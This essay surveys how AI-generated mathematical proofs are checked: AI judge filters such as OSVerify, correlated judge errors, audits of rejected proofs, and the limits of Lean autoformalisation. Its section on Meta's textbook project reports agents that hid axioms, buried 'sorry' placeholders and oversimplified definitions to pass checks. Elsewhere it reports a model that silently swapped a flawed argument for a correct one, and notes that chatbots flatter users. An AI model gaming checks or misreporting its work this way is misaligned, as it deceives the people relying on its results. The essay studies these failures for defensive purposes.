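- FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to the problems in First Proof's first two batches, 35 of them valid.

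The judges were deliberately weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini. A leading model could solve many of these problems itself and compare answers, so we would learn little from it about judging problems that no model can reliably solve.

The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
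|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Reject if any of 16 judgements rejects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 19.7 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Reject above the best threshold of 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the method, even if it caught errors, rejected so many valid solutions that it could stay under the 5% limit only by passing everything.

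With this judge, OSVerify passed an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting across the three benchmarks. Training the validator on examples of real and false errors raised the reduction to 57%.

The Putnam100 results are the least convincing. Humans wrote all the valid solutions, which are the official ones, and AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so a judge could do well by recognising the style. The trained validator had a particular opportunity to do this because its training included hundreds of false alarms about official Putnam solutions. With no false rejections allowed, training raised the TNR from 0% to 85.8% on Putnam100 but only from 50.4% to 57.8% on FirstProof-Eval. The smaller gain is a better guide to what training would do for research mathematics.

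### Where extra computing stops helping

Adding more votes soon stops helping. Going from 16 votes to 64 left the true negative rate at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval and lowered it from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100.

Collecting more votes from the same judge only measures that judge's opinion more precisely. Suppose a judge finds an invalid proof convincing 80% of the time and a valid proof convincing 75% of the time. With a thousand votes on each, we would know these percentages very well, but the invalid proof would still look better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of imperfect verifiers, models this by giving each candidate its own fixed chance of acceptance, so repeated calls on the same candidate are not independent.

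OSVerify gains more than voting from extra computing because it can use it to look in new places. With about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution on Putnam100, voting reached a TNR of 41.4% and OSVerify reached 86.2%. OSVerify's gains also level off, with most of the benefit of splitting coming by the second round. Extra validation votes helped mainly under the strictest limits on false rejections. When none were allowed, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the TNR on FirstProof-Eval from 38.7% to 56.5%.

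Training the validator didn't help on Hard2Verify, because a validator can only confirm errors that the proposer raises, and the proposer was already the bottleneck.

### Rejecting on a single objection

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recommends rejecting a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw, but the same rule scored close to zero in most of Nie and colleagues' tests.

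Suppose 16 independent checks each have a 20% chance of rejecting an invalid proof and a 5% chance of rejecting a valid one. A majority vote would almost never reject the invalid proof, since only about three checks would reject it on average. Pessimistic voting, which rejects a proof if any check does, would reject the invalid proof 97% of the time, but would also reject the valid one 56% of the time. This is why Huang and colleagues found majority voting almost useless, and why pessimistic voting exceeds a 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs.

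To save compute, their best version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and stops at the first flaw. On 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, it raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 68% to 84%, but also raised the FNR from 7.7% to 14.3%. At a base rate of 5%, experts would need 4.5 reviews per valid result instead of 7.7, but the filter would reject almost twice as many valid results. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how easily the AI can produce another valid proof.

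Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a solution that the human graders had marked as correct. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in six it had found a minor one, and in four its objection was nonsense. With a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense.

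Nie and colleagues ran into the same problem with Hard2Verify. They had to relabel as invalid five of the 42 solutions originally marked valid, including one that relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. If 12% of the "valid" solutions in a test are wrong, a filter that catches them all will appear to have a false negative rate of at least 12%, and a user who requires a rate of 5% or less will reject the better filter.

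### Pseudo-formalisation

Proof assistants can check a formal proof mechanically partly because it consists of self-contained pieces with explicit assumptions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to get this advantage while keeping proofs in ordinary language.

A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The modules may rely on each other's conclusions, but not in a circle. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any conclusions taken from other modules are correct. Another call to the model collects the objections and identifies the serious ones, based on how strict the user wants to be. The procedure can run several times, and a proof is accepted only if it passes every run.

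In one AI solution to an olympiad problem, an early lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later argument used the lemma as if it meant that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but has members of both signs. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the rewritten version put the lemma right next to the argument that misused it, and the checker caught the mistake.

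For research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues tested error detection on 16 of the AI answers from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 distinct errors. One run of GPT-5.5 with the rewriting found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were correct. The same model without the rewriting found 54%, and 76% of its objections were correct. The test excluded borderline cases because it included only answers on which all the referees agreed.

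They also collected 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 specific errors. Even after eight runs with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the method missed roughly 40% of the errors. A field that relied on this filter alone would let through many papers with errors.

The model may also fill a gap in the proof as it rewrites it, without flagging the change, and the checker will then approve a proof that the author never wrote. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any discrepancies, but this model can also make mistakes.

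The two methods work well together. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues used pseudo-formalisation to propose errors and OSVerify's validator to check them. With no false rejections allowed, the true negative rate rose from 0% to 92.6%.

### Eleven preprints with mistakes

For research papers, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak judges with leading models. The AI reviewer OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier, each of which claimed progress on a central problem, such as the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

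This is impressive as refereeing, but whether OSVerify was right to object to these papers depends on what "valid" means. If it means that the proof is correct as written, all 11 were invalid. If it means that the main theorem is true and the argument can be repaired, a filter that rejected them would have discarded 11 good results. OSVerify's distinction between minor and substantial errors is meant to deal with this, but people have to decide where to draw the line. For important claims, it would be safer to send the paper back with the list of errors than to discard it. Because all 11 papers contained mistakes, they can't be used to estimate how often OSVerify would wrongly object to a correct one.

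Another case suggests that the method can find errors that strong models miss on their own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs in the three places it affected. Shurui Liu worked on both the proof and OSVerify, so a similar result from an unconnected team would be useful.

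### Thresholds set on old problems

In the main experiments, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they then used to measure performance. Someone filtering new manuscripts can't do that, because nobody knows yet which ones are valid.

In their one test of the realistic procedure, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming to wrongly reject fewer than 5% of valid ones, and then applied it to Putnam100. OSVerify wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid solutions (4%) and correctly rejected 45 of the 58 invalid ones (78%). Voting rejected nothing, because the only threshold that met the target was one no solution could reach.

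OSVerify's threshold transferred from one set of official Putnam solutions to another, but moving from competition problems to research papers is much harder, partly because papers are longer. If a filter has a 0.5% chance per page of confirming a false alarm, it will wrongly reject about 5% of valid ten-page proofs and 39% of valid hundred-page proofs. A threshold that is safe for short proofs would therefore reject too many valid long ones.

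A field could set its own threshold using enough known valid proofs of the right kind. Nie and colleagues required 90% confidence that the false negative rate (FNR) is below 5%, which takes at least 45 valid proofs. People rather than AI systems wrote 17 of the 94 solutions in FirstProof-Eval, and only 35 of the 94 are valid, so the 5% limit in the research-level results allows just one false rejection. A filter with a true FNR of 13% would stay within that limit about one time in twenty.

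### Retrying until something passes

Candidates have often passed a check before they reach a field's filter. Many AI systems write a proof, have a model check it, and try again until the check succeeds, which makes the final proof look better tested than it is.

A judge that rejects 95% of invalid proofs and 5% of valid ones would be better than any in the table. On an easy problem, where half of the attempts are valid, 95% of the proofs it passes would be valid. On a hard problem, where one attempt in a hundred is valid, it would pass 95 valid proofs and 495 invalid ones out of 10,000 attempts. The system will eventually submit a proof that passes, but only 16% of those would be valid.

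*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that, in general, as the number of retries grows, the chance of getting a correct answer approaches but can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, and found that the more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Anyone who submits AI-written proofs should therefore say how many attempts each took, since a proof that passed on the first try deserves more trust than one that passed on the five-hundredth.

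### Judges with the same blind spots

Using several different models as judges has the same weakness as adding referees from one speciality: they tend to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians measure this with an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0, this is n. When ρ is 1, it is 1, however many judges there are.

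*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between AI judges' errors on tasks in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models, each given two different prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A panel that mixed strong and weak models gave more independent evidence than the three strong models, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for theirs.

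*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

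Neither study used proofs, and some of Kohli's "errors" may be sentences that reasonable people disagree about. But shared errors are likely to become a bigger problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

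For filtering, the most worrying overlap is between the judge and the author. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it. OSVerify's two stages have the same weakness because the proposer and the validator normally run on the same model. If that model accepts a false theorem, the proposer won't raise an objection to it, and the validator may reject objections from other sources.

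### Auditing the rejects

An expert who reads everything that passes the filter will find the invalid candidates it let through, but not the valid ones it discarded. A filter could discard half of all valid results and its users would see nothing wrong, except perhaps that they had fewer valid results than they hoped for.

Even audits of accepted work are rare. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes one, in a system whose AI workers reviewed their own results and accepted 828 of 831. A fresh AI verifier rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. Those 206 were not a random sample, so the 10% rejection rate can't be generalized to the whole collection. The audit also didn't cover rejected results.

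To measure the FNR, experts would have to review a random sample of what the filter discarded. They should receive these mixed with candidates that passed, without knowing which is which, because a reviewer who knows that a proof has failed will go looking for reasons to agree. If they find valid results in the sample, they can scale up to estimate how many the filter lost:

FNR ≈ estimated valid results lost ÷ (estimated valid results lost + valid results kept)

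Estimating how many valid results a filter discards takes many reviews, because few of the rejects are valid. In the example of 2,000 candidates, the better filter discards 1,107, of which five are valid. If experts review 100 of the rejects, there is a 62% chance that they will find no valid ones. They could then be 95% confident only that the filter had discarded no more than about 30 valid results. Since it kept 95 valid results, its false negative rate could still be as high as 24%. Reviewing 300 rejects without finding a valid one would lower that upper limit to about 9%, but at nine hours per review it would take 2,700 hours.

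Experts can use their time better by sampling the rejected candidates unevenly. They might review one in five of those that only just failed and one in fifty of the rest, then count each valid candidate they find in the first group as five and each in the second as fifty. The clear failures still need some review because a judge with a blind spot can confidently reject a valid candidate.

It takes much less work to plant proofs that experts already know to be valid and see whether the filter rejects them. If 45 planted proofs all pass, experts can be 90% confident that the filter rejects fewer than 5% of valid proofs of that kind. The planted proofs should be unpublished, so that the judge can't recognise them, and written by AI, so that they resemble the real candidates. But they will mostly be conventional, because experts have already understood and approved them. Only a random audit can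 show whether the filter discards valid proofs that use an unfamiliar approach.

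## Proof assistants, and whether the formal statement matches the claim

An AI judge can only estimate whether a proof is valid. A proof assistant such as Lean can check it conclusively, but someone must first write the proof in the assistant's formal language. For a deep theorem this used to take experts years, so very few papers came with formal proofs. AI systems can now translate ordinary mathematical text into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. Anthropic has announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for part of its October release.

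People can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without reading 13 million lines of Lean, but someone has to read the formal statement to confirm that it is Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who wants to know whether a paper's argument is right may learn nothing from Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, based on an example that Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) give in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*:

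```
theorem small (x : Nat) (h : x < 2) : x + 3 < 5 :=
  Nat.add_lt_add_right h 3
```

The first line is the statement that if x is a natural number and h is a proof that x < 2, then x + 3 < 5. The second line is the proof term, an expression built from h and results that Lean has already checked. Here it uses a lemma from Lean's library that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality keeps it true.

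In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 7 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a proof that x < 2 has the type "x < 2". To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement:

1. h has the type x < 2.
2. Applying the lemma to h and 3 gives a term of type x + 3 < 2 + 3.
3. The statement requires the type x + 3 < 5. As 2 + 3 evaluates to 5, the types match, and Lean accepts the proof.

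If the final 3 were a 4, the term would have the type x + 4 < 2 + 4, and Lean would reject it.

The kernel, a small program inside Lean, makes this comparison. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it has only the machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. People and AI systems usually write tactics, which are commands that search for a proof term, instead of writing long terms directly. A tactic can be complicated and buggy without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the term it produces. Lecture notes from MIT describe all such code, including the output of language models, as "untrusted search".

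### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel could have a bug that makes it accept a false theorem. One remedy is to recheck the proof with an independent kernel, such as lean4lean. Trail of Bits calls for more work on independent kernels.

Axioms need more attention, because anyone can add one and Lean cannot check that new axioms are consistent. An example in *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, adds a false axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in one line. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, so any others deserve an explanation. An author might reasonably assume a published theorem as an axiom if it would take too long to formalise. But by Rute's (2025) rule of thumb, each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

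An AI can also skip a step by writing "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. Searching the code for "sorry" is the quickest check, but searching one file misses gaps in the other files that a proof relies on. The command #print axioms catches these too, because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A "sorry" anywhere in that chain appears as sorryAx.

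Lean's list of the axioms behind a proof also shows whether the proof relies on compiled computation. The kernel is slow at big calculations, so an author can have a compiled program do one and tell Lean to accept the answer. The reader then has to trust the compiler as well. Trail of Bits used a mismatch between Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions to get a bogus proof past the ordinary check. The list of axioms still exposed it, and Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

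Lean's own guide to validating proofs arranges the checks from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem in the editor | Finds unfinished steps and any "sorry" in this proof |
| #print axioms | Finds the same gaps in everything the proof relies on, plus extra axioms and compiled computation |
| lean4checker | Finds theorems that a program has added without the kernel checking them |
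| comparator | Protects against code that changes the meaning of the statement or tampers with the computer |

The guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so comparator is the safest choice for checking them. A reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation from the rest of the computer, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the statement in the reader's file.

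A machine-checked proof doesn't help if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended, and Lean's conventions make that mistake easy. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 1 ÷ 0 is also 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions will misunderstand some theorems that involve subtraction or division.

### Correct Lean proofs of incorrect arguments

People use Lean to find some proof of a given theorem, and also to translate a written text while preserving its meaning, including the steps of its arguments. These two tasks are easy to confuse. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that an AI can succeed at the first and fail at the second.

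In the simplest example, GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relies on factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the factorisation gives −1 while the polynomial gives 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. If a student handed in the original argument with the note "verified in Lean", the argument would still be wrong, because Lean had checked only the corrected version.

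In another example, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof in Lean. The claim was that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

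Such substitutions are unsurprising because an AI typically revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the original argument. If the argument is wrong, the AI can get its code accepted only by changing the argument.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One Millennium Prize problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can stop being smooth after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two.

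They found a mismatch in Lemma 8.6. For a function F on a two-dimensional periodic surface, the lemma considers the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F, and bounds the size of that function and its first m derivatives. The bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper, but on the first m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and add up a bound for each wave. Undoing the differentiation can multiply a wave by roughly its frequency, which uses up one derivative. Each further derivative of F that we can control makes the bounds shrink faster as the frequency rises:

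- In the paper, four extra derivatives minus the one used up leave bounds that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³.
- In Lean, five extra derivatives minus the one used up leave bounds that shrink like the fourth power.

In two dimensions the total is finite for any power above 2, so both methods work. The Lean code uses an existing general bound that happens to involve the fourth power. The result it proves is weaker because it assumes more about F, but the main theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger version, since Lean accepted the theorem without it.

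A second, deeper mismatch is in the bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper's bound uses only a measure of the size of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean version also requires a measure of how steeply that difference varies. The paper relies on a cited theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about them that follows from a short calculation, probably because it was easier to formalise.

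Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute OpenAI's theorem, but they argue that referees should give its written proof the same scrutiny as any other, because Lean has not checked it. They write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they take no position on whether the written proof is right.

They also show that AI can help with the comparison. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told it where to look, though, and they say that confirming the mismatches by hand was slow and delicate.

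### Harder than the halting problem

A better translator may not eliminate these two mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, or recognise every text that has no faithful translation.

Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. It defines a as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(a + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

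The remark is school algebra, but it only makes sense if a exists. Take the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It has a solution for every n (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so there is no smallest n without a solution, and a does not exist. A faithful translator should decline to translate the remark. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives a = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

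To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to work out, for any polynomial, whether a exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Mathematicians later showed that for any program there is a polynomial equation, with at most nine unknowns, that has a solution exactly when the program stops. So even for a single n, no general method can determine whether the equation has a solution.

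With a device that always answered the halting problem correctly, we could test n = 0, then n = 1, then n = 2, and stop at the first n whose equation has no solution. This would find a if it exists, but otherwise we would keep testing for ever and never learn that it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, even with the device, no method can determine whether a exists for every polynomial. They also construct harder and harder definitions, without limit, by nesting more conditions of the form "there is a number such that for every number…". This is what they mean by their informal claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

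### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorem shows that a translator that always answers will be wrong about some texts, but not that it will be wrong about many. Despite Turing's theorem, programmers constantly write programs they can prove will stop. Mathematicians likewise rarely define "the smallest n such that…" without first showing that such an n exists. A translator can also say that it doesn't know, or ask the author.

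The theorem doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof either. Anyone who finds the two relevant lines can see that m + 4 differs from m + 5. A careful comparison of the two texts would help most with such cases, and no theorem rules that out.

Many readers only want to know whether the theorem is true, so they don't need the written argument to match the Lean proof. In a forum exchange between Paulino, Dvořák and West (2025), Martin Dvořák advises such readers to check the statement and every definition it depends on, then accept any proof that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, recommends the same division of labour.

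How much work it takes to check that a formal statement matches the claim depends on the definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2. It fits on one line of Lean and uses only addition and powers, so a student could check the statement in minutes. By contrast, stating the existence of Yang–Mills theory takes a chain of specialised definitions, which the committee of five physicists had to check.

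If an expert could check the average formal statement in an hour, checking one for each of the 719 manuscripts that remain in OpenAI's October release would take 719 hours, compared with about 6,500 hours for refereeing them at nine hours each. The one-hour figure is a guess, and most of the manuscripts would need Lean proofs first. But even at three hours per statement, checking statements is a much more realistic job for a field than refereeing every manuscript.

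Mathematicians who build on a paper need its arguments, because they borrow lemmas and methods as well as theorems. Someone who applies Lemma 8.6 to a function with only m + 4 well-behaved derivatives relies entirely on the paper's written proof, and Lean's acceptance of the main theorem won't reveal a mistake in that proof.

### An audit for fidelity

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) propose a procedure for finding such mismatches in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They separate the author's claim, the artefact that a tool runs (such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script), and the tool's verdict. A good tool gives a correct verdict on the artefact, and the audit checks whether the artefact matches the claim.

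An artefact is statement-faithful if it has the same objects, conditions and conclusion as the claim, down to every number, and if everything the claim mentions exists. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's route. The author chooses which of the two to require. The procedure then works roughly as follows:

1. Someone copies the claims word for word and freezes them before any tool runs, so that nobody can later swap a claim for an easier one.
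2. An AI writes a separate version of each claim for each tool, always starting from the frozen text. If it translated one tool's code into another's, a single misreading would spread to all of them.
3. The AI translates each artefact back into plain language as literally as possible. An example is "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only".
4. An auditor, which may be another AI, looks for extra axioms, uses of "sorry" and default values such as the 0 that Lean returns for an empty set. The auditor sees the claims, the source and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of the AI that built them.
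5. The auditor runs perturbation tests, which change one condition or constant at a time and repeat the check.
6. The auditor logs every mismatch as critical, major or minor, and proposes a verdict on each claim.

The polynomial from the first example shows how a perturbation test works. It equals −9 at x = −2, so the claim that it is never negative is false without the condition x ≥ −1. If someone deletes that condition and the Lean proof still passes, the theorem in the code must differ from the claim.

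The back-translation is a weaker check, because a model that misread a claim the first time may describe the resulting code as if it matched the claim. Eigner and colleagues treat the back-translation only as a signal.

There are five possible verdicts. When more than one applies, the worst wins. The table lists them from best to worst, with cases that would fit:

| Verdict | Meaning | A case that fits |
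|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference | A Lean theorem with the same conditions, numbers and argument as the paper |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by another argument | The polynomial with the wrong factorisation |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correct statement whose proof still contains "sorry" |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet tell whether the two match | A claim with two possible meanings |
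| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Lemma 8.6, with m + 5 in place of m + 4 |

A changed statement ranks below a failed proof because readers will take a proof of the wrong statement as an answer to the author's question, while a failed proof misleads nobody.

People make decisions at four points. Before the run, the author states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation that matters. After the tools have run, the author reviews how the AI interpreted ambiguous wording. After the audit, the author decides for each mismatch whether to try again, accept it with a label, amend the claim or give up on it. At the end, the author accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms a record of which decisions came from people and which from the AI.

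Eigner and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person involved. The first is the impossibility result, which is weak support because a person can't settle an undecidable question either. The second, which is a good reason, is that authors write ambiguous sentences and only they know what they meant. The paper's demonstration illustrates this.

The demonstration covers only two claims. All three tools (Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean) proved the first, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second is that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one, and MATLAB was inconclusive on both. The three tools took 91 seconds in total.

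Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit itself on the example, so the demonstration shows that the system can split an ambiguous claim, but not that the audit can catch an unfaithful translation. Nobody yet knows what share of mismatches the audit would find or how many hours it would take. One AI wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have made the same misreading in each. A fair test would plant known mistranslations among faithful ones and count how many the audit catches.

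### How often AI mistranslates

The largest attempt to measure how faithfully formal statements match their sources comes from a Meta project that translated 26 open-access textbooks into Lean. Rammal and colleagues built AutoformBot, a system of AI agents that ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents spent about a week on each book and produced more than 45,000 definitions and theorems in total, in about 500,000 lines of code.

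The team wanted to formalise 4,007 statements from the books and counted 2,855 of them (71.3%) as successes. The success rate ranged from 40% for a book on Lie groups to 98.9% for one on real analysis. To count, a formal statement had to keep the full meaning of the original, and its own proof couldn't use an unjustified "sorry" or axiom. A theorem could still count if its proof used another theorem from the book whose proof was incomplete.

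Three AI judges graded each statement, using a map of which results depend on which. They needed the map because the agents kept finding ways to pass checks without doing the mathematics. Agents hid axioms deep in the code, or moved a "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing proof) into a minor lemma. When the team made the reviews stricter, agents put the axioms in less obvious places. The most damaging shortcut was to oversimplify the definition of a complicated object, such as a manifold or a scheme, because every theorem that used the definition was then no longer about the intended object.

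Rammal and colleagues report that human experts who inspected one of the books agreed with the AI judges. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who judged other books much more harshly. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which the team claimed 56% and concluded that the true figure was 0%. The only book with a claimed score of 56% is on the geometry of manifolds, so an oversimplified definition of a manifold would explain how every statement could be wrong. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, for which the team claimed about 60%, and found that the successes were exactly the results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

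These problems don't make the whole library worthless. Counting all 40 successes in the manifolds book as failures would lower the total only from 71.3% to 70.3%. Nugent's complaint also differs from McCarthy's, because a theorem that repeats one in Mathlib can be faithful even though it adds nothing. But the 71.3% comes from AI judges, which seem to have been badly wrong about at least one book. If Lean experts checked a random 100 of the 2,855 successes, they could estimate the share that are real to within about ten percentage points. Meta's June slides (2026) list working with Lean experts on faithfulness as a next step.

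The remaining 28.7% isn't the rate of mistranslation either, because it includes statements that the agents failed to prove. Sorting results by how they fall short is more informative. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) does this for 330 results in mathematical finance, labelling each one as a full formalisation, a thin wrapper around a theorem already in the library, a reduced version with extra assumptions, or a placeholder. With such labels, readers of the algebraic geometry book would have known immediately which results were new.

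None of these figures measures how often AI mistranslates research papers. Textbook results are older and more standard than the contents of OpenAI's October release, and even *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for autoformalising graduate-level mathematics, leaves research mathematics for future work. Claude Opus 4.6 is also well behind the best current models, so the textbook project would probably go better today. Automated scores for how well a formal statement matches its source could reduce the work of reviewing, but *From Solvers to Research* cautions that a good score doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing.

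### Readers who refuse to trust the code

Some mathematicians won't look at AI-written Lean code at all. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Under the Partition Principle, if a set A can be mapped onto a set B, then B can be mapped into A without two elements landing in the same place. The mathematician Asaf Karagila has long been interested in this problem and had promised a bottle of whisky for solving it. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, refuses to award the whisky. The post "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI" reports that some people dismissed Karagila's criticism of OpenAI because Karagila had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to.

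The kernel has already checked the proof, so those people would gain little from reading it. Someone does need to read the formal statement, and in this case there is a lot to read. The theorem is about what follows from the standard axioms of set theory without choice, so the Lean code has to define those axioms in some form. If the definition accidentally left one out, Lean could accept a proof of a weaker result under the same name.

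Karagila (2026) complains in an earlier post, *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, that chatbots' opinions of people's ideas are unreliable, partly because chatbots try to please the user. The complaint is not about Lean. Eigner and colleagues suspect the same tendency contributes to unfaithful translations, but they say nobody has established this.

A reader who distrusts an AI's formal statement of a theorem can write their own and check that the AI's proof establishes it. A commenter on *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post that presents an AI-assisted Lean proof of a conjecture, had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand. The commenter added a little code to connect the AI's proof to the handwritten statement, and ran the result through comparator. The commenter had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier, but any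 such assumption would have made the connection fail. This method requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean, and for a theorem like the one about the Partition Principle, writing the statement would be a serious project in itself.

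## Checking and comparing large numbers of logical systems

If OpenAI's theorem about the Partition Principle is right, set theory with the Partition Principle is weaker than set theory with the axiom of choice. Neither axiom system is true or false in the way a theorem is, because derivations start from axioms. For example, mathematicians use both Euclidean geometry, in which exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point off that line, and hyperbolic geometry, in which many do.

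People can still learn a lot about an axiom system by testing it and comparing it with others, and machines can do most of this work.

### What people can check about an axiom system

People usually show that a system is consistent, or free of contradictions, by finding a model, which is a collection of objects for which all the axioms hold. For example, the whole numbers are a model of the three axioms for "less than" from earlier: nothing is less than itself; if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c; and everything has something greater. These axioms are therefore consistent.

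An axiom is independent of the others if they neither prove nor refute it. The whole numbers show that no two of these axioms refute the third. Three tiny models show that no two of them prove it either:

- A single object that is less than itself breaks only the first axiom.
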